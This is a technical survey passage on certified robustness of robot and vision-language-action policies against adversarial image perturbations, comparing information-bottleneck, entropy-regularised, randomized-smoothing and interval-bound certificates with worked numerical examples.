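Most of the gain from the token limit comes from the Goal suite, where success rose from 55.8% to 95.8%. All the Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. When Chen and colleagues swapped the instruction and kept the image, the policy's visual tokens changed by 49.7% with the limit and 5.4% without it. The variational penalty reduced this change from 49.7% to 13.6% and lowered success on Goal to 33.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty compresses all visual detail alike, including detail the current instruction requires.

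The improvement therefore seems to come from selecting the right details rather than from keeping the total information low. The 48 tokens contain 36,864 continuous numbers, so their size puts no useful limit on how many nats they can carry. The comparison uses one training seed. Its test scenes resemble the training data, so it measures ordinary performance, not robustness.

### What low average information proves

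A policy trained with an information bottleneck can still react violently to a rare input, because the reaction adds very little to the average information the policy uses. Suppose a policy moves right if a corner pixel is lit, as it is in one training image in a million, and left otherwise. Its action carries about 0.000015 nats of information about the image, so the penalty for keeping the reaction is tiny. If no training image has the pixel lit, the information and the penalty are both exactly zero.

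Low average information limits how often an image can move the policy's actions far from their overall distribution. I(X; A) is the average, over images, of the KL divergence between the policy's action distribution for an image and its overall action distribution. Divergences are never negative, so at most a fraction I(X; A)/t of images can have a divergence above t. For this policy, at most three images in 100,000 can have a divergence above 0.5 nats. But this bound applies to images drawn from the training distribution, and an attacker can choose one of the exceptions. Ruling them out requires a bound for every allowed image, which the capacity certificate provides.

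### A bound on cost from the bottleneck

Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, prove a guarantee for a controller that acts on a compressed representation of the robot's state. They design the controller as if it knew the state exactly, but on the real robot it must work from sensor readings. Let p be the joint distribution of state, representation and action in the design, and p̃ the distribution with real sensors. I is the information that the representation keeps about the state. If, at a given step,

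D(p̃‖p) ≤ I/β,

then the average cost of that step with real sensors is at most

ln E[e^cost] + I/β,

where the average E is taken under p. Adding up the steps gives a limit for the episode.

The proof uses the same inequality as MINE, which states that the average cost under p̃ is at most ln E[e^cost] plus D(p̃‖p). This holds for any controller, however much information it uses. The information I appears only in the condition on D(p̃‖p), so a tighter bottleneck lowers the limit on average cost by covering fewer disturbances, and at I = 0 the theorem covers only the undisturbed robot.

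The limit can be accurate when costs are small. If a failure costs 1 and happens 10% of the time, the theorem limits the average cost under a disturbance of 0.05 nats to at most 0.21, and the true maximum is 0.207. Rare large costs make the limit very loose. If one episode in 1,000 costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 0.1, but the term ln E[e^cost] in the limit is about 93.

For the policy that reacts to the corner pixel, always lighting that pixel changes the distribution by at least 13.8 nats. With β = 1, the theorem covers disturbances of at most 0.000015 nats, so it is correct but offers no protection against this disturbance.

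*Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) extends the method to policies that learn from camera images, using MINE to estimate the information. The paper restates the theorem with β in different places, and this version fails when β is below 1. With β = 0.1, I = 0.05 and a 10% failure rate, it gives a limit of 15%, but disturbances that meet its condition can raise the failure rate to almost 50%. All the experiments used β of 1/5 or less, so the theorem does not support their results.

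Those results show a clear tradeoff between performance and robustness. In a version of the lava problem with continuous movement, the bottleneck policy learned to drive into the wall and then move right to the goal, which hardly requires a sensor. Its average cost was 36.2 in training conditions and 37.4 with the strongest sensor noise, while a standard policy's rose from 31.0 to 172.4. When catching a ball from camera images, the bottleneck policy missed by 0.18 m in training conditions and 0.27 m with the strongest image noise, while the standard policy missed by 0.09 m and 1.87 m.

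Changing the wall behind the ball gave less consistent results. The bottleneck policy did better with six of seven new textures, but it still missed by 1.2 m with one of them. In a grasping task, it failed less often when the mug was turned to new angles (13.2% against 18.2%), but both policies failed about 36% of the time when the mug was in new positions. The grasp depends on the mug's position, so a bottleneck cannot safely discard that information.

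### Bounded rationality and differential privacy

A guarantee for individual inputs appears in Pacelli and Majumdar (2021), *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*. Their controller chooses an action u in state x at random, with probability proportional to

P₀(u) e^(−β H(x, u)).

Here P₀ is a default distribution that ignores the state, and H is the cost of the action. This rule gives the lowest average cost for a given average KL divergence from the default, which is why it is called boundedly rational. A small β keeps the controller close to its default, and a large β makes it pick the lowest-cost action almost every time.

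If an error in the estimated state changes the cost of each action by at most Δ, the probability of any action changes by a factor of at most e^(2βΔ). One factor of e^(βΔ) comes from the action's own weight and the other from the sum that normalises the weights. This is the differential-privacy condition, with the state in place of the database. Pacelli and Majumdar obtain Δ by multiplying the distance between the true and estimated states by a limit l on how fast the cost can change. If some actions exceed that limit, the condition holds only with probability 1 − γ.

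The condition implies that the total variation distance between the two action distributions is at most tanh(βΔ). Suppose a controller chooses between two moves, where the wrong one has cost 1 and the correct one has cost 0. If its default gives both moves equal probability and β = 2.2, it makes the correct move 90% of the time. If the error shifts each cost by at most 0.05, the bound on total variation is 0.11, while the actual distance is at most 0.022. The policy that reacts to the corner pixel violates the bound because its probability of moving right jumps from 0 to 1.

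The smooth cost function provides this protection, not the limit on average information. If H changed abruptly when the corner pixel lit up, the same rule could produce a controller that reacts strongly to the pixel but has equally low average information.

Their main theorem limits how much the average cost rises when the controller has to use an estimated state:

increase ≤ (1/β) E[exp(2βl · distance + D(P_x‖P₀))],

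where P_x is the controller's distribution of actions in state x. The exponent is never negative, so the limit is at least 1/β even when the estimate is perfect and the true increase is zero. In the two-move example it is 0.82, compared with 0.11 from the limit on total variation. The theorem can still apply where costs have no maximum and total variation gives no limit. For several steps, the distances add up inside the exponential. With the same error at each of 220 steps, the limit would contain a factor of e^48.

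In simulation, a controller with a small β took a longer route through a wide gap instead of a direct one through a narrow gap. For a simulated drone hovering in a vertical plane, the best value of β gave a lower cost than standard controllers whenever the state estimate contained errors, but a higher cost when the estimate was perfect. Pacelli and Majumdar leave open how tight the theorem's limit is and how to compute it efficiently.

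Applying the condition to a VLA would require an explicit cost for each action and a limit on how far a pixel change can move the estimated state. Finding that limit for a neural network that estimates the state from an image is the same as the original certification problem.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for randomness, so training maximises

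average of Σ [reward + α H(action | state)].

With n possible actions, an action carries at most ln n − H(action | state) nats of information about the state, so the entropy bonus also pushes the policy towards using less information.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove two results for α = 1. The first concerns an adversary that changes the reward function. The set of allowed changes limits the average, over the states the policy visits, of

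ln Σ e^(original reward − changed reward),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. If this average may be at most ε, then for a single decision the worst case is the original average reward plus the policy's entropy, minus ε. Maximising the entropy objective therefore maximises the worst case. With two actions and ε = 1, the adversary can lower the average reward by 0.31 if the policy picks each action half the time, and by 0.67 if it picks one of them 90% of the time. The adversary gains most by cutting the reward of the action that the policy uses most.

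The second result covers changes in how the world responds to actions, such as a new obstacle. Training must use a pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the real reward with the randomness of the next state. This objective gives a lower bound on the reward under every allowed change. The set of allowed changes grows with the policy's randomness. For discrete actions, its size is at least the number of steps times the average entropy per step. This size limits only the average change, so the changes can still be large in a few states.

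Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push an object to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often went around it. They stress that this robustness appears only when the weight on entropy is fairly large.

Neither theorem covers a perturbed camera image, because both assume that the policy receives the true state. Suppose a policy moves left with probability 0.9 when the corner pixel is dark and right with probability 0.9 when the pixel is lit. Its entropy is 0.33 nats either way, but an attacker who lights the pixel cuts the probability of moving left from 0.9 to 0.1.

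## Divergence certificates for policies with added noise

Adding random noise to every image, after any attacker has changed it, makes the policy's response depend on a range of nearby images. This weakens attacks that exploit the policy's reaction to one rare image. The noise also makes it possible to prove a limit on how far any perturbation of a given size can shift the policy's actions, whatever network computes them.

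### The Gaussian certificate

Suppose the robot's software adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a clean image x, the policy receives a sample from a Gaussian centred on x. Under attack, it receives one from a Gaussian of the same width centred on x + δ. The distance between the centres is ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared colour changes, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

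D = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

Processing cannot increase a divergence, so the distributions of the policy's actions are at least as close as the inputs. Pinsker's inequality would convert this into a limit on total variation, but Gaussians allow an exact formula, which Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derive:

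TV = 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The two distributions differ most in the probability that the noisy image lies closer to x + δ than to x. This probability is Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) under attack and 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) without an attack, and the formula is the difference between the two.

With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, the divergence is 0.125 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation at 0.25, and the exact value is 0.20. Therefore, no perturbation of this size can change the probability that the gripper closes by more than 0.20. If an action coordinate lies between −1 and 1, its mean can move by at most twice the total variation, or about 0.39.

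The guarantee holds against attackers who know the image and the network's weights, provided they cannot predict the noise. Inputs that the attacker cannot change, such as the robot's joint angles, need no noise because they are the same with and without the attack.

### Why camera images are hard to certify

The same guarantee is useless against the pixel attacks in Tai's experiments. If an attacker changes each of the 49,152 colour values in a 128 × 128 frame by 8/255, ‖δ‖ is √49,152 × 8/255, or 6.96. With σ = 0.5, the total variation distance is then 1 to eleven decimal places. Reducing it to 0.20 would require a σ of about 14, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

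With a norm of 0.25, which gave the useful limit of 0.20, an attacker can change a single colour value by 64 levels out of 255, or about 4,100 values by one level each. Changing all 49,152 values by one level gives a norm of 0.87, more than three times as large.

Robots with few inputs are easier to protect. If a controller reads four numbers and an attacker can shift each by up to 8/255, the norm of the perturbation is at most 0.063 and the total variation at σ = 0.5 is at most 0.05. Shrinking an image before adding noise helps for the same reason. Averaging the frame over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels leaves 768 values, each of which can still change by at most 8/255, so the maximum norm falls from 6.96 to 0.87. The limit on total variation is then 0.62, but the robot has to work from a 16 × 16 image.

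Adding the noise to the encoder's features would also reduce the number of inputs, but the certificate would then need a proven limit on how far a pixel change can move those features. Tai's measurements under PGD show only how far that one attack moved them.

### Using the policy's clean success rate

Total variation gives the same bound for every policy. A tighter bound can be computed from how often a particular policy succeeds with noise alone. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) provides a general method for computing such bounds that works with many kinds of noise and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

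An f-divergence between Q and P is the average, under P, of f(Q/P), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z ln z gives the KL divergence, and f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation. The certificate takes three steps:

1. Find a number c such that no allowed perturbation moves the noisy input further than c from its clean distribution.
2. Give the attacker more power than they really have, by letting them choose any input distribution within that distance.
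3. Calculate the lowest average outcome that this stronger attacker could cause.

The last step looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but it has an equivalent form with only two unknowns, ν > 0 and η:

lowest average = max over ν, η of η − νc − ν E[f*((η − J)/ν)].

J is the outcome with noise but no attack, E is its average, and f*(u) is the largest value of uz − f(z) over z ≥ 0. An engineer can therefore compute a certificate by running the policy many times with noise and recording J. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower limit, but a poor choice gives a looser one. With the KL divergence, the formula becomes the Gibbs bound of Pacelli and Theodorou, with reward in place of cost and the attack's divergence in place of the sensor's information.

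The choice of divergence matters. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time with noise alone, at σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, the guaranteed success rates under attack are:

| Divergence | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| KL, through Pinsker's inequality | 65.0% |
| Total variation | 70.3% |
| KL, solved exactly | 72.2% |
| Hockey-stick family | 78.3% |

For a chosen θ of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of Q(event) − θP(event) over all events. When θ = 1, it equals total variation. The failure rate under attack is at most θ times the clean failure rate plus the divergence. In the example, the best θ is 1.67 and the divergence is 0.05, so the failure rate under attack is at most 1.67 × 10% + 5%, or about 21.7%.

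For Gaussian noise, using every θ gives a limit that no method can improve without knowing more about the policy. It has a simple form. If the clean success rate is p, the success rate under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst possible policy fails on exactly those noisy images that lie furthest in the direction of δ, which are the ones that the attack makes most common. The advantage over total variation grows as p approaches 1. With p = 99%, the guarantee in the example is 96.6%, while total variation gives only 79.3%.

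### Policy smoothing over a whole episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extends this formula from one decision to an episode. The policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting, so it runs the network only once per step. The attacker has a single budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of ‖δ‖² over all steps, and may save it for the steps that matter most.

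An adaptive attacker makes certification harder. The noise at step one affects the robot's action, which the attacker sees and can use to choose the perturbation at step two. Taken together, the attacked observations then no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. They then show that, in the worst case over all tasks and policies, an attacker does as well by using the entire budget on one number in the first observation as by spreading it out. With Gaussian noise, the evidence that separates an attacked episode from a clean one depends only on the total squared size of the perturbations. The certificate is therefore the one-step formula with B in place of ‖δ‖.

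For rewards other than success or failure, the formula applies at each reward level, and the results add up to a guaranteed average. Suppose a policy earns at least 1 point in 99% of episodes and 2 points in 90%, for an average of 1.89. At B/σ = 0.5, the guaranteed shares are 96.6% and 78.3%, so the guaranteed average is 1.75.

Long episodes weaken the certificate. If an attacker uses ‖δ‖ = 0.25 at each of 100 steps, the total norm is √100 × 0.25 = 2.5. At σ = 0.5, total variation can then reach 0.99, and a policy that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack has a guaranteed success rate of only 0.4%. To keep the loss of success below 10 percentage points over a 220-step episode, the norm at each step must stay below 0.0085, which is about a two-level change in one colour value per frame. Each decision can then shift by at most 0.0068 in total variation, almost exactly the limit under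 the capacity certificate.

Kumar and colleagues tested small networks on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They trained the policies with noise and estimated each certificate from 10,000 episodes, at 95% confidence. They present the rewards as graphs, and the comparison with attacks has two parts:

- **Undefended policies under attack.** In pole balancing and a one-point version of Pong, these policies earned less on average than the smoothed policies are guaranteed to earn under any attack within the same budget.
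- **Smoothed policies under attack.** These policies earned far more than their certificates guarantee. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Their attack averages over 128 noise samples to choose each perturbation, but the policy then acts on a single noise sample that the attacker can't foresee.

The certificates failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 points. The formula covers the worst case, in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, but losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next. Attacking every point with equal strength requires a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, and the amount of noise the policy tolerates does not grow with it. A robot task such as putting a cup on a plate is closer to the one-point game, because dropping the cup can end the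 episode.

The number of test episodes also limits the certificate. If all 10,000 episodes succeed, the true success rate is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence. The guaranteed rate falls below one half once B exceeds 3.4σ, however robust the policy is. Keeping it above one half against an attack of 8/255 on one 128 × 128 frame would require σ above 2.

Running the tests also takes time. One-point Pong took about 0.4 seconds per episode, so 10,000 episodes took a little over an hour. If a VLA took 0.2 seconds per decision, 10,000 episodes of 220 steps would take five days on one machine.

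### Certificates for total reward from f-divergences

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) applies the f-divergence method to the total reward of an episode. It chooses ν and η using a small set of noisy episodes and evaluates the certificate on a larger set. The method also covers attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the observations, and attacks that replace some of the robot's actions.

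Mu and colleagues report higher guaranteed rewards than policy smoothing gives for the same attacks, and attribute the gain to avoiding separate reward thresholds. Any gain must come from handling a finite sample or a limited set of thresholds better, because with unlimited samples and every threshold, the policy smoothing bound of Kumar and colleagues is already exact for a one-step task whose reward falls steadily as the first noisy number rises.

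Li and colleagues extend the method to operators who care more about bad outcomes than good ones. They replace the average reward with

(1/β) ln E[e^(β × total reward)], with β < 0,

which gives low rewards extra weight. For a policy that earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.90 and this measure at β = −0.6 is 0.87. If an attack can lower the success rate to 78.3%, the measure falls to 0.73. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the measure depends only on the success rate, so the risk-sensitive certificate adds nothing to the ordinary one. It matters when rewards vary more widely.

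The experiments cover a simulated lunar landing, pole balancing and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than those trained to maximize average reward, particularly for large attack budgets. In the landing task, the certificates improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. In the repair problem, a cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious policy wastes money on repairs. A similar tradeoff may explain the landing results.

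Li and colleagues report only certified rewards. They do not attack the policies or state how many episodes they sampled, so it is unclear how far the certified rewards are from the rewards under attack, or how much sampling the certificates need. Their graphs for the landing task extend to an attack budget of 1, although the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05. Total variation reaches 0.99 at a budget of 0.26, so beyond that point the certificate depends almost entirely on the worst episodes, which a sample may not contain. The confidence calculation needs the full range of possible outcomes, not just the range seen in the sampled episodes.

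Li and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. The result of Kumar and colleagues justifies this for the two kinds of budget they test, but they state the method for a wider family of budgets, and for some of these an attack spread over many steps is stronger. For example, if the budget limits the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the changes, an attacker who changes one number by the same amount at each of 100 steps achieves a total Euclidean norm 3.2 times as large as one who spends the whole budget on a single number.

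Another problem is that the printed algorithm applies the exponential after every step, whereas the formula applies it once to the total reward, so code that followed the algorithm literally would compute a different quantity from the formula.

### CROP's certificates for actions and rewards

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify policies that choose from a short list of actions by estimating the future reward of each. Their smoothed policy averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is at most

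(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With σ = 0.5, values of 0.8 and 0.4 give a certified radius of 0.27, while 0.52 and 0.50 give 0.013. Increasing σ enlarges the radius for a given pair of values but tends to bring the two values closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task. In Freeway, σ up to 1.0 worked, while most policies in Pong needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

Wu and colleagues offer three certificates for the total reward over H steps, in which the attacker may use a norm of up to ε at every step:

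- **A limit on the average reward.** It subtracts √(2/π) × ε√H/σ times the range of possible rewards. With 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the loss is at most 16% of the range. The total variation formula gives 8%, so the constant is about twice as large as it needs to be.
- **A limit on a percentile.** The median reward under attack is at least the reward at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without one. In the same example that is the 42nd percentile. With ε = 0.25, it is the reward that only one episode in 3.5 million falls below.
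- **A search over episodes.** For each state, the method works out which actions an attacker could provoke, follows every resulting branch, and returns the lowest reward found. This needs a simulator with no randomness, and the number of branches can explode.

Mu and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues' proofs cover only attackers who do not adapt. The percentile formula is the same as Kumar and colleagues' formula with B = ε√H, so their proof shows that it also holds against attackers who do adapt.

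Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods and compared the certificates with the rewards the policies earned under PGD attacks. No attacked reward fell below its certificate. The percentile certificates came much closer to the attacked rewards than the average-reward certificates did, and the certificates from the search matched them exactly over a wide range of attack sizes. But in Pong, the search gave useful certificates only for small attacks. Some policies earned the same reward under PGD but had very different certificates, so an attack test alone could not distinguish them.

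The search would not work for OpenVLA, which has far too many possible actions at each step and outputs token probabilities instead of estimates of future reward.

### Majority votes in vision-language models

A simpler way to certify a single decision is to run the model on many noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed this for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, building on a method that used differential privacy. If a share p of the noisy copies gives the same answer, that answer keeps its majority for every perturbation with a norm up to σΦ⁻¹(p). At that norm, the guaranteed share from the earlier formula drops to one half. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this limit is 1.16.

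Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, adapt the vote to models that write text. A plain vote would count two sentences with the same meaning as different answers, so a second model, the oracle, first sorts the answers into classes. For a service robot with a short list of commands, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", the commands are the classes.

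The experiments use LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, and ask whether it refuses harmful requests. The noise has σ = 0.5 and each certificate has 99.9% confidence. The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when every copy gives the same answer:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Reported time on four A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.8 seconds |
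| 1,000 | 1.23 | 38 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | not given |

In the tests, the average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000 copies and about 60% of that with 1,000. The share of prompts with a certified answer was about 15% and 10% lower, respectively. Seferis and colleagues compute these radii for prompts from an earlier study of image attacks, but their main results do not include a success rate for attacks on the smoothed model. They also report that vote shares for VLAs are mostly close to 1, as for image classifiers, but the certificates they plot are for LLaVA's answers.

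If a robot's decisions took as long as LLaVA's answers, using 100 copies per decision would take ten minutes over 220 steps, and using 1,000 copies would take over two hours. Each certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the 220 is wrong can be as high as 22%.

Seferis and colleagues conclude that, with two classes, the vote remains a safe estimate as long as the oracle is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose the model refuses 43% of the time, and the oracle recognises every refusal but mistakes 30% of harmful answers for refusals. The vote then counts about 60% of responses as refusals, and the certificate wrongly treats refusal as the majority response. Robot commands that need no interpretation avoid this problem.

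Voting works poorly for OpenVLA because the noisy copies may produce hundreds of slightly different movements, none with a majority. Taking the median of each action coordinate works better, and the percentile argument used by Wu and colleagues certifies that median. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, the median under attack lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the actions produced from noisy copies of the clean input. If those actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median moves by at most 0.05. The bound from total variation alone allowed the mean to move by 0.39 because it does not depend on how closely the actions cluster.

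### What the noise would cost a VLA

Guo and colleagues found that image noise with σ = 0.27 made OpenVLA fail nearly every episode. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 adds almost twice as much noise, so it would be useless for OpenVLA without retraining.

The 60.9% success rate that OpenVLA reached under the weaker noise after retraining allows a rough estimate of a certificate for a VLA, if the noise is Gaussian and the software draws it afresh at every step. Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed success rate is

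Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.609) − B/0.27).

The guaranteed rate stays above 50% only while B is below 0.076, which is equivalent to changing one colour value by 19 levels in one frame of the whole episode. If the attacker changes every colour value of a single 128 × 128 frame by one level, the guaranteed rate drops to about 0.2%. The policy's actual success rate would probably remain close to 60.9%, since one level is tiny compared with the noise. The guaranteed rate is much lower because it must hold for every policy with the same success rate, including one that might react to exactly the pattern the attacker chose.

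### Interval bounds

Interval bounds certify a policy without noise, sampling or any information measure. They repeat the calculation from the three-input brightness example at every layer, giving each number in the network a range of possible values. CARRL, which Li and colleagues describe, uses such bounds to find the lowest future reward the network could estimate for each action under any attack within the budget, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Kumar and colleagues note that this protects the network's estimate of the reward, not the reward the robot earns.

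These bounds suit attacks that change every pixel slightly, because the starting ranges are exactly the pixel limits and the number of pixels does not enter directly. They also hold with certainty, whereas a certificate from samples has a small probability of being wrong. However, they can be loose because the ranges ignore how numbers depend on each other. Suppose one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next adds the two results to get 2x. If x and y can each change by ε, each intermediate result can change by 2ε, so the interval method allows the sum to change by 4ε, while the true limit is 2ε. Ten successive pairs of such layers can make the limit 1,024 times too large.

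CARRL tracks some of these dependencies through linear approximations, but Wu and colleagues say it is suitable only for tasks with few inputs. Interval methods also need the network's weights and a rule for each type of layer. A noise certificate needs neither, so the same proof covers a small pole-balancing network and OpenVLA's 7-billion-parameter language model.
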